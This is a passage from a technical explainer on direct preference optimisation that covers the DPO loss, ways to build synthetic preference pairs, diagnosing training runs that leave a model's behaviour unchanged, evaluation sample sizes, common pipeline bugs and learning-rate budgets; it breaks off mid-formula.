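# More data, more epochs or a higher learning rate: strengthening preference training without overfitting to synthetic pairs

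## How preference training works and where synthetic pairs come from

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to raise the probability that a language model gives the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers apply it after the model has learned language from a large body of text and gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers. Preference training suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tone or a sensible degree of caution, and developers now also use it to improve mathematics and coding.

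Most of the published evidence concerns one algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function that needs only a fixed set of preference pairs.

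Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with it because it is simple and performs well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that DPO takes less compute than methods that generate new answers during training, works where no program can check an answer, and gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides some direct support for the last claim. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 71.9 on a set of benchmarks when reinforcement learning followed SFT directly, and 74.1 when DPO came in between. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

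### From imitation to comparison

In SFT, the model is given a prompt and one good answer, and training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in that answer. This can only move the model towards the text it is given. A preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, so training can also move the model away from the rejected answer. The label indicates which answer is better, but not by how much or in what way.

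*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between SFT and DPO in a small experiment. It used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headers per answer, and defined "better" as "more headers". SFT on answers with three headers lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headers and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word its own header. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal header counts left it at 6.1.

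Both answers in those pairs had fewer headers than the model already produced, but training on the difference between them pushed the model to use far more than either answer had. The procedure didn't depend on headers being useful. DPO teaches whatever difference consistently separates chosen from rejected answers, whether or not the designer intended it.

### The DPO loss

DPO works with two copies of the model. Training changes one of them. The other, the reference model, stays frozen at the starting point, which is normally the model that came out of SFT. Both copies compute a log-probability for each answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens. The loss for one pair is then

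loss = −log σ(m)

m = β · [ (log π(c | x) − log π₀(c | x)) − (log π(r | x) − log π₀(r | x)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one.
- π(c | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the chosen answer, given the prompt. π₀(c | x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer.
- The first round bracket is how far the chosen answer has moved in log-probability since the start. The second is the same for the rejected answer.
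- β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer sets, often to 0.1.
- m is the reward margin. It is positive when the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −100. After some training, the figures are −118 and −104. The chosen answer has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 4, a relative gain of 6 for the chosen answer. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.6. The loss, which starts at 0.693 for every pair, has dropped to about 0.44.

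The formula comes from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used: maximise the average reward R(x, y) of the model's answers y, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it here, one samples answers from the trained model, takes log π − log π₀ for each and averages. The result is zero in theory only if the two models agree exactly. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this problem has a known solution,

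π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π* is the best possible model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model: R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, puts the probability that c beats r at σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains inside σ is exactly m. Minimising −log σ(m) therefore fits the observed preferences by maximum likelihood, with the language model serving as its own reward model.

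In the same solution, a given difference in reward shifts log-probability by that difference divided by β, so a larger β leaves the model closer to the reference at the optimum.

How strongly a pair acts on the model depends on its margin. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to the weights, is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(c | x) − ∇log π(r | x) ]

Since training moves against the gradient, the square bracket raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−m), is the weight of the pair, and it shrinks as the margin grows:

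| Reward margin m | Loss | Weight, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 176% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.6% |

A pair affects training most while its margin is negative, meaning that the model ranks the two answers wrongly by this measure. By m = 4 the pair contributes almost nothing, but its weight never reaches zero, so the loss has no finite optimum. Rafailov and colleagues report that the weighting is necessary because the model's text could degenerate without it. With β at 0.1, a margin of 4 means that the two answers have moved apart by 40 units of log-probability, or 0.1 units per token if all the movement falls on one 400-token answer.

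The margin is often misunderstood because it measures change since the start of training, not which answer is now more probable. In the example above, the margin is positive, but the trained model is still far more likely to write the rejected answer (log-probability −104) than the chosen one (−118). Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* makes this point with a simplified variant of the loss. If the reference model gives the wrong answer a higher probability, the new model can satisfy that loss and still do the same. The original loss starts at 0.693, with every pair at half its maximum weight, so Cho is wrong to say that it too starts near zero and leaves little to learn.

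The margin is also only a difference, so it can grow while both answers become less likely. If training had taken the pair to −125 and −115, the margin would be 1.0, larger than before, even though the chosen answer had become less likely. Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* that the log-probability of chosen answers can fall in real runs while the margin widens. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair contains no information about those.

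A common variant, length-normalised DPO, divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens before subtracting one from the other. This is meant to reduce the advantage of long answers. It also makes the difference much smaller, so developers use a β of 5 or 10 instead of the 0.1 typical of ordinary DPO, and β values from the two versions are not comparable.

### Batches, steps and adapters

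The training program processes one batch of pairs at a time, averaging the gradient over the batch and then changing the weights once. This change is called an optimiser step, and the learning rate scales its size. An epoch is one full pass through all the pairs.

The number of training steps is pairs times epochs divided by batch size, and it can be low. With 2,000 pairs and a batch size of 64, one epoch takes about 31 steps and three epochs take about 94. Curci and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 128 pairs in each, a total of 128,000 presentations of a pair, compared with 2,000 in one epoch of the small run. Learning rates for DPO are also usually tiny, often below one millionth, so 31 steps may barely change the model.

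Many practitioners do not train all the weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices in each layer. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add two matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. In DPO, switching off the added matrices gives back the reference model, so a second copy does not have to be held in memory.

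### Four ways to build synthetic pairs

Originally, the model being trained wrote both answers and people chose between them. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so open projects now mostly use synthetic preferences, in which AI models write the answers, assign the labels or do both. Four methods produce most of this data, and they differ mainly in their reason for labeling one answer as better.

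**A strong model against a weak one.** The developer sends each prompt to two models of clearly different ability and labels the stronger model's answer as chosen, without anyone checking individual pairs. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which has roughly a fiftieth of the parameters. One reason was that there were too few open reasoning models to assemble a varied pool. Further SFT on the large model's answers had made the Olmo model worse, but the same kind of answer was useful when paired with a poor one. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the same two Qwen models were used to produce more than 250,000 pairs for SmolLM3, a small open model.

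The stronger model need not be very strong. Geng and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The trained model matched the average score of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of AI labelling. Some labels in such data are wrong because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Curci and colleagues focus on a more systematic problem, which is that any consistent difference between the two models' answers also predicts the label.

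A developer can **collect answers from a pool of models and have another AI model rate them**. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large open dataset built this way. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was shown all four answers together to keep its scoring consistent, and it had to explain its scores. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that answers in the same style would vary in quality.

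*Tulu 3* (2024) follows this pattern with GPT-4o as the judge. It uses the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one. The choice of judge made little difference in its tests, where the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judges. However, a judge's biases, such as one toward long answers, still affect the labels.

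One way to make synthetic pairs is to sample several answers from the model that is about to be trained and have a grader sort them. The grader may be a reward model, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs the code. These pairs are called on-policy because their answers come from the model in training, while pairs with answers from other models are off-policy. On-policy pairs contain text that the model tends to write, but their labels are only as accurate as the grader.

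Preference data can be partly on-policy. Tülu 3 includes 19,444 pairs in which one answer comes from the model itself and the other from a different model, along with 96,911 fully off-policy pairs built from the same source of prompts. On-policy data also becomes less on-policy during training, because the model changes with each step and the data doesn't. Online versions of DPO deal with this by generating new pairs during training. For off-policy data, when the model that wrote the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers. This reduces the mismatch, because the model starts closer to the text it will have to compare.

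Developers can also create the rejected answer by deliberately prompting a model for a worse one. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave one model two versions of each prompt, identical except for a short description of the assistant, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. Each answer was labelled by the version that produced it, so no judge was needed. The two versions were worded as similarly as possible so that the answers would differ in the intended quality and little else.

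Human raters preferred models trained on Yang and colleagues' pairs to models trained on pairs labelled by an AI judge. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, the harmlessness scores were 5.62 to 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model they were closer, at 4.71 to 4.29, so the benefit may come mostly from avoiding a weak judge. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs and then applied reinforcement learning, so this is indirect evidence for DPO.

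A narrower technique creates a rejected answer that differs from a good one in a single property. For nearly 20,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original. A developer who wants to teach accurate figures could take a correct answer and replace one number. This technique gives the most control over what a pair teaches, but it also produces rejected answers that no model would have written unprompted, and these can show traces of how they were made.

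### When the run ends and the model behaves as before

A DPO run can finish without errors and show a falling loss, yet produce a model that its owner can't tell from the old one. *Tulu 3* reports a similar case. An early SFT model averaged 55.7 on the project's benchmarks before DPO and 55.2 after three epochs of standard DPO on UltraFeedback (β = 0.1, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, batch size 32). Too few training steps is an unlikely explanation, because using one pair for each of the dataset's roughly 64,000 prompts would give about 6,000 steps over the three epochs.

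One epoch of length-normalised DPO on the same dataset, at the same learning rate and with β at 5, raised the average to 57.3. Three epochs with β at 2 lowered it to 46.8. The same source of pairs could therefore leave the average flat, raise it or lower it substantially, depending on the settings.

If a model's test score doesn't change after preference training, its owner can add pairs, repeat the existing ones, raise the learning rate or rebuild the pairs. These remedies address different problems. The updates may have been too few or too small, the two answers in each pair may barely differ in the intended way, or the model may have learned some other difference between them. The behaviour may also have changed without the test detecting it. The score alone is not enough to identify the cause, so the owner also needs measurements taken during the training run.

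## Finding out why the behaviour did not change

Three measurements can distinguish the four possible explanations for an unchanged test score: the loss and reward accuracy on the training pairs, the same figures on pairs held out of training, and a comparison of answers the model writes before and after training.

| What happened | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | New answers | What to examine next |
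|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not fit the pairs | Loss still close to 0.693 | The same | As before | The code, then the number and size of the steps |
| It fitted them, but nothing carried over | Low loss, high accuracy | Accuracy near 50% | As before, or changed erratically | The number of pairs and the consistency of their labels |
| It ranks unseen pairs correctly but writes as before | Low loss, high accuracy | High accuracy | As before | The size of the margin, and how far the pairs resemble the model's own text |
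| Its answers changed and the test missed it | Low loss, high accuracy | Usually high accuracy | Different | The test |

The held-out figures are easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source DPO program, lists evaluation on held-out pairs as off by default. A developer who turns it on should split the data by prompt, because the model can score well from memory on any prompt that is also in the training set.

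During the first epoch, the ordinary training log is nearly as informative as an evaluation on held-out pairs, because the program computes each batch's margins before it trains the model on that batch. From the second epoch on, training accuracy partly measures memorisation, and only held-out pairs show what carries over to new pairs.

High held-out accuracy is still weak evidence if the held-out pairs come from the same generators as the training pairs, because a classifier that uses only style might do equally well on them.

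### Reading the training log

The loss should start at 0.693, because the trained model and the reference model begin as identical copies. Hugging Face's program prints averages over ten steps by default, so a developer has to run an evaluation before training to see the starting value. If that value is different, the two copies differ, and later readings are hard to interpret until the developer knows why.

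The log records separate rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. Each reward is β times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Dividing a reward by β gives this difference in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gain of 1 nat multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

The *DPO guide* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service, includes a sample log from step 50 of a run with β at 0.1. The loss is 0.684, the accuracy is 56.9% on 255 pairs, and the chosen and rejected rewards are 0.054 and 0.032. On average, the chosen answers have gained about 0.54 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model, and the rejected ones 0.32, so the model has barely begun to separate them. The accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so 56.9% is only modest evidence of learning.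 These figures are unremarkable because the run was 8% complete, but at the end of a run they would mean that the model had not fitted the pairs.

The same log prints a margin of 0.002, a tenth of the difference between the two rewards. The loss curve is convex, so the average loss over many pairs can't be lower than the loss at their average margin. For a margin of 0.002 that loss is 0.692, and the logged loss is lower, so the difference between the rewards is the right figure. The printed margin seems to include β twice. Programs differ in such details, so it is worth subtracting the two rewards by hand once.

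Runs with the same loss can have very different accuracies, so both are needed to diagnose a run. If every pair has a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.644 and the accuracy is 100%. If half the pairs have a margin of 1 and the other half −0.5, the loss is the same but the accuracy is 50%. In the first run the model has moved slightly in a consistent direction, and more or larger steps may be enough. In the second it has moved further, but in the wrong direction on half the pairs, which suggests that the labels conflict or that the model is learning something other than the intended preference.

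The margin can widen while both answers become less likely, so the developer should also check the chosen and rejected rewards separately. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by suppressing rejected answers rather than raising chosen ones. Some drop in the chosen answers' probability is therefore normal, but it did real damage in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), where models trained only to refuse unsafe prompts refused less often than before.

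As a control, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) scores a fixed set of answers, including unrelated and corrupted text, under both the reference and the trained model. Reporting the change in the chosen answers' probability separately from the margin helps to distinguish a real gain for good answers from a general loss of probability.

For all these comparisons, the rewards are easier to interpret than the raw log-probabilities the program also prints. A raw log-probability depends heavily on the length of the answers in the batch, and the reward reduces this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same answer.

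### From a margin to a change in behaviour

A loss of 0.60 looks like clear progress from 0.693. To see how much the model has moved, one can invert the loss formula:

σ(m) = e^(−0.60) = 0.549, so m = ln(0.549 / 0.451) ≈ 0.196

If the margins vary between pairs, their average is somewhat higher. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.196 means that the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 1.96 nats relative to that of the rejected one. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, this is 0.0065 nats per token, which changes the probability of each token by less than 1%. A model that always picks the most probable token would then write nearly the same text as before, because its choice would change only where the top tokens were almost equally probable.

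All 1.96 nats might instead fall on one decisive token, such as the first word of a refusal. That would multiply the token's odds by e^1.96, or about 7. A behaviour with a probability of 1% would go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 7 to 99, which is a probability of about 7%.

| Average loss | Margin | Nats per answer (β = 0.1) | Nats per token, over 300 tokens | A 1% behaviour, if one token decides it |
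|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 1.3% |
| 0.65 | 0.088 | 0.88 | 0.003 | 2.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.196 | 1.96 | 0.0065 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.433 | 4.3 | 0.014 | 43% |
| 0.40 | 0.710 | 7.1 | 0.024 | 92% |

These figures indicate scale and are not limits. A habit that recurs throughout an answer can build up from small changes, as the section headers did in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. But the table shows why two runs with the same loss can differ so much in their effect, though it applies only to ordinary DPO. In the length-normalised version with β at 5, a margin of 0.196 corresponds to 0.039 nats per token, or nearly 12 nats over 300 tokens, which is six times as much movement for the same loss.

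Preference training may not concentrate its changes on the tokens that matter most. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the DPO reward weights every token equally, even though a model's first tokens influence everything it writes after them. They truncated the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had models complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. Most of the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers appeared in the early tokens.

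The proposed remedy is to shorten the longer answer in each pair to the length of the other. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers that adjusts for length, this raised the score of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 12.9% to 24.7% and that of a Llama 3 base model from 16.9% to 28.4%. The gain was less clear for a model that had already gone through instruction training. Its length-adjusted score rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but its unadjusted score fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and it did worse on a second benchmark. Shortening also changes what the model learns about length from the pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of early tokens.

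### Correct ranking with unchanged answers

Preference training often fails to teach a model even to rank good answers above bad ones, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). They counted a pair as correct only if the trained model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy, the figure in training logs, is more lenient because it counts a pair as correct if the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began.

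On the stricter measure, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and two open models trained with DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Length accounts for part of this, because chosen answers tend to be longer and longer answers have a lower total probability. Dividing by length raised the four models' scores on one validation set from 40–42% to 53–54%, which is still close to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training on human preferences. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss formula explains why. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches βc, where the pair's loss is −log σ(βc). In the earlier example, with reference log-probabilities of −120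 and −100, c is 20, so the margin would have to reach 2 and the loss would have to fall to 0.127. A loss of 0.60 is low enough to reverse a disadvantage of only about 2 nats.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's answers at different stages of training to see how ranking accuracy related to the quality of its writing. At first, ranking accuracy and the share of comparisons won rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the share of wins fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. These experiments used small models and a single dataset. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it to track training, but treats it as a predictor of performance only within a certain KL divergence from the reference model.

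Later work found the opposite combination, a model that ranked answers almost perfectly but wrote no correct ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on descriptions of graphs, each paired with two answers. The chosen answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was a route that did not. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. By the reward measure, the trained model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but it did not generate a single correct cycle, even for the graphs in its training data.

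Razin and colleagues prove that a model can separate all correct answers from all incorrect ones by a margin of δ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.196 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7. If the starting model wrote a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about seven times in a million.

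Poor ranking doesn't prove that training failed either. *RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on a wide range of preferences. It included the DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the model's change in log-probability as the score. Tülu 3 ranked about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% for the best dedicated reward model of similar size tested, yet the same DPO training had produced a useful open model. Held-out accuracy is most informative on pairs that resemble the intended use.

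In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case of a model ranking answers well but writing badly. They trained Llama 2 7B to rank lists of four answers about driving, using a loss based on average log-probability per token and no reference model. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way under this loss.

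The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that affected chosen and rejected answers alike. In the four collapsing runs examined in detail, it lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats per token but moved the margin by at most 2.7. Checking the two log-probabilities separately would have exposed most such failures, but not all. In one Gemma 2 model, the chosen answers became slightly more probable while most of the model's samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". This failure is a good reason to read samples from any run, but it is unlikely to explain a DPO run that changed nothing, because ordinary DPO at its usual settings did not collapse even with three times the standard amount of training.

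A more common reason that a model ranks the pairs correctly but still gives the same answers is that it would never have written either answer in the pair. An answer with a log-probability of −118 has a probability of about 1 in 10^51, so making it thousands of times more likely has no direct effect on what the model writes. The behaviour changes only if the update carries over to answers that the model does write, which is why Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends either doing a light round of SFT first or using pairs generated by the model itself.

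A developer can check for a mismatch between the preference pairs and what the model writes without more training. The developer samples several answers per prompt from the starting model, sorts them by whether they show the intended behaviour, and computes the reward margin between the two groups under the trained model. A clear margin on the original held-out pairs but none on the model's own answers would suggest a mismatch.

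### How large a behavioural test has to be

Suppose that training raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 25%. If each model answers its own random set of prompts, the number of prompts that each one needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.20 · 0.80 + 0.25 · 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at the usual 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 200 prompts per model, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4 points. A true improvement of 5 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, so a flat result is weak evidence that training had no effect.

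The number of prompts needed falls quickly as the effect grows. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 prompts per model. For rare behaviours, telling 1% from 7% takes roughly 160, but telling 1% from 2.4% takes more than 1,300. The table above shows that smaller change for a loss of 0.65.

Both models should get the same prompts, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose the behaviour appears on 40 of 200 prompts before training and on 50 after. If it started on ten prompts and stopped on none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 500 attempts. If it started on 30 and stopped on 20, the totals would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

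Sampling several answers per prompt also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of prompts and noise due to a model answering the same prompt differently each time. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the second kind, but that is usually the larger one when similar models answer the same prompts.

Wang analyses a coding benchmark of 164 questions on which models score about 50%. If the analysis ignores that two models answered the same questions, their scores must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods should work well for comparing a model before and after a weak DPO run, since the two behave alike on most prompts. But sampling more answers cannot make up for prompts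 that do not represent the intended use.

Detecting small effects takes many inputs, even when they are paired. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs to detect differences of 1.5 to 6 points in model decisions, and a third of the biases it detected still had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that benchmark results include the smallest difference the test could have detected. Any claim that a DPO run changed nothing should also include that figure.

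The KL divergence between the models before and after training can show whether behaviour changed, even if the test measures the wrong behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over a whole answer, averaged over the prompts. If it is 0.005 nats, no behaviour can have changed by more than 5 percentage points on those prompts. If it is several nats and the test score is flat, the model is writing differently in some way that the test doesn't measure. Estimates near zero are noisy when they use only the sampled tokens, so it is better to compare the two models' full distributions at each position.

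A test can also miss a change because it measures the wrong thing. SmolLM3's benchmark scores looked fine during development, and Hugging Face discovered only by talking to the model that it ignored instructions to adopt a persona. A bug had removed the developer's instructions from every training conversation. Fixing the bug had no effect on the benchmark scores.

### Faults that look like a weak signal

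The SmolLM3 bug occurred during SFT, but similar faults can make a DPO run look as if it had too few pairs or too low a learning rate. Most of these faults take minutes to rule out.

**Chat template.** A chat model takes conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's DPO program adds this format if the dataset stores conversations as lists of messages, but leaves plain text unchanged. A developer who supplies plain text trains the model on unformatted prompts and may test it on formatted ones, where the effect of training can be much weaker. Printing a fully processed training example next to a test prompt, with any markers visible, shows whether their formats differ.

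Truncation can remove the difference between the two answers in a pair. By default, the same program keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence. This limit covers the prompt and the answer together, so an 800-token prompt leaves 224 tokens for the answer. If two answers differ only after the cut, they become identical and the pair contributes nothing to training. Long reasoning answers are especially at risk because they often reach their conclusion at the end. The developer should count how many pairs exceed the limit and how many become identical after the cut.

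If the developer doesn't supply a reference model, Hugging Face's program uses the model as it stood before DPO. A developer who does supply one can choose the wrong one, such as the model from before SFT. The same mistake can happen when DPO uses LoRA and the program gets its reference by switching off all adapters. If SFT also used LoRA and nobody merged its matrices into the main weights, this gives back the model from before SFT, so the program measures change from the wrong starting point. In either case, the initial loss will normally differ from 0.693.

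**Numerical precision.** Rounding can erase weight updates when the weights are stored in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of one millionth, a typical update is about a hundred times smaller than that gap. Training programs normally avoid the problem by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. In an earlier stage of SmolLM3's training, a bug in Hugging Face's software stored weights and gradients in BF16, and the loss was very different as a result. In a DPO run, the loss might hardly move. Comparing the saved weights with the originals shows whether they changed at all.

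A LoRA run saves the added matrices, called the adapter, separately from the main model. If the evaluation program loads only the main model, it tests the model from before training. A strong hint of this is that, with random sampling turned off, the answers to every prompt are identical before and after training. A firmer check is to compute the reward margin for a few training pairs inside the evaluation program and compare it with the value in the training log.

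Adapters also need a higher learning rate. Hugging Face's default for DPO is one millionth, but its documentation recommends about ten times that for adapters, which developers have to set by hand.

### Overfitting fifty pairs on purpose

One short run can test most of the training setup at once. The developer picks about 50 pairs whose answers differ obviously near the start, for example pairs in which every chosen answer opens with the same unusual phrase, and trains on them until the loss is close to zero. With a batch size of 10, 40 epochs give 200 steps. The learning rate can be several times higher than usual, because the developer discards the model after this test.

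The loss should fall below about 0.05, which corresponds to a margin of 3, and the accuracy should reach 100%. The model should then use the phrase when it answers the same 50 prompts in the real test program. If the loss stays near 0.693, either the updates are not reaching the weights or processing has made the two answers identical. If the loss falls but the phrase never appears, the likely cause is the adapter or the chat template at evaluation. The behaviour should be easy to learn, because the model in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment fitted its training pairs perfectly and still could not produce a correct answer.

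Once this works, the developer can repeat the run with 50 of the real pairs. If the model fits them and answers those prompts differently, the pairs can change its behaviour, so the original run probably had too few steps, steps that were too small, or pairs that conflicted with each other. If the model fits them but still answers as before, a longer run on the same data may not help, and the check on the model's own answers is the better next step.

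Passing doesn't show that the pairs teach the intended preference, because a model can also memorise 50 pairs with random labels. Training a second copy with the labels reversed gives some protection against misreading the result. The behaviour should then move the other way, as the number of headers did when Geng and colleagues reversed their labels.

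## Setting the learning rate and beta

Once the code has passed the checks above, one of the most likely causes of an unchanged model is a learning rate too low for the length of the run. This is easy to test because the developer changes only one number and keeps the same pairs. Developers can easily make this mistake by copying a setting from a larger run. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in DPO, and later projects have used that figure as a starting point. At that rate, training can change a model substantially over the many steps of a large dataset, but a few thousand pairs may barely change it.

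### How far the weights can travel

Most DPO runs use Adam or its close relative AdamW as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

change = −learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

Here ε is a constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001 for many steps, the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate each time. A steady gradient a hundred times smaller would move it about as far. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average in the numerator is small and successive steps partly cancel.

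With steady gradients, a weight therefore moves about the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, calls this sum the learning-rate budget. Most schedules raise the rate from zero and then lower it back to zero, so the budget is roughly half the peak rate times the number of steps.

Tülu 3's preference data started from about 271,000 prompts. At one pair per prompt and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 2,100 steps and has a budget of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. At the same peak rate, the earlier 31-step run on 2,000 pairs has a budget of 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 68 times smaller. A weight of 0.02 could change by about 2.6% in the large run and by 0.04% in the small one.

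To match the large run's budget, the small one would need a peak rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is probably too high. When noise dominates the gradients, the distance moved grows more like the square root of the number of steps, and raising the rate about eightfold, to 4 × 10⁻⁶, would be enough. The budget is useful for spotting a run that could not have moved far, but not for finding the best rate.

Trying several learning rates takes little time on a small dataset. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 36,299 pairs in 12.4 hours. At that speed, an epoch on 2,000 pairs takes about 40 minutes, so a developer could test five rates in under four hours without writing or judging any new answers.

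### Warm-up, decay and batch size

Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps, while Adam's averages are still based on very few gradients. Decay then lowers it so that the model converges. Geng and colleagues warmed up over the first 3% of steps and then used cosine decay. Alrashed (2024), in *SmolTulu*, warmed up over the first 10% and then used linear decay. Both schedules average about half the peak learning rate, so the choice between them matters little here.

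A warm-up set as a fixed number of steps can leave a short run badly undertrained. If a developer copies a 100-step warm-up into a 31-step run, the learning rate reaches only 31% of its intended peak, and the budget is about a third of what it should be. Training logs normally include the current learning rate, so a developer can check this quickly.

Batch size affects the budget through the number of steps:

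budget ≈ ½ × (peak learning rate / batch size) × pairs × epochs

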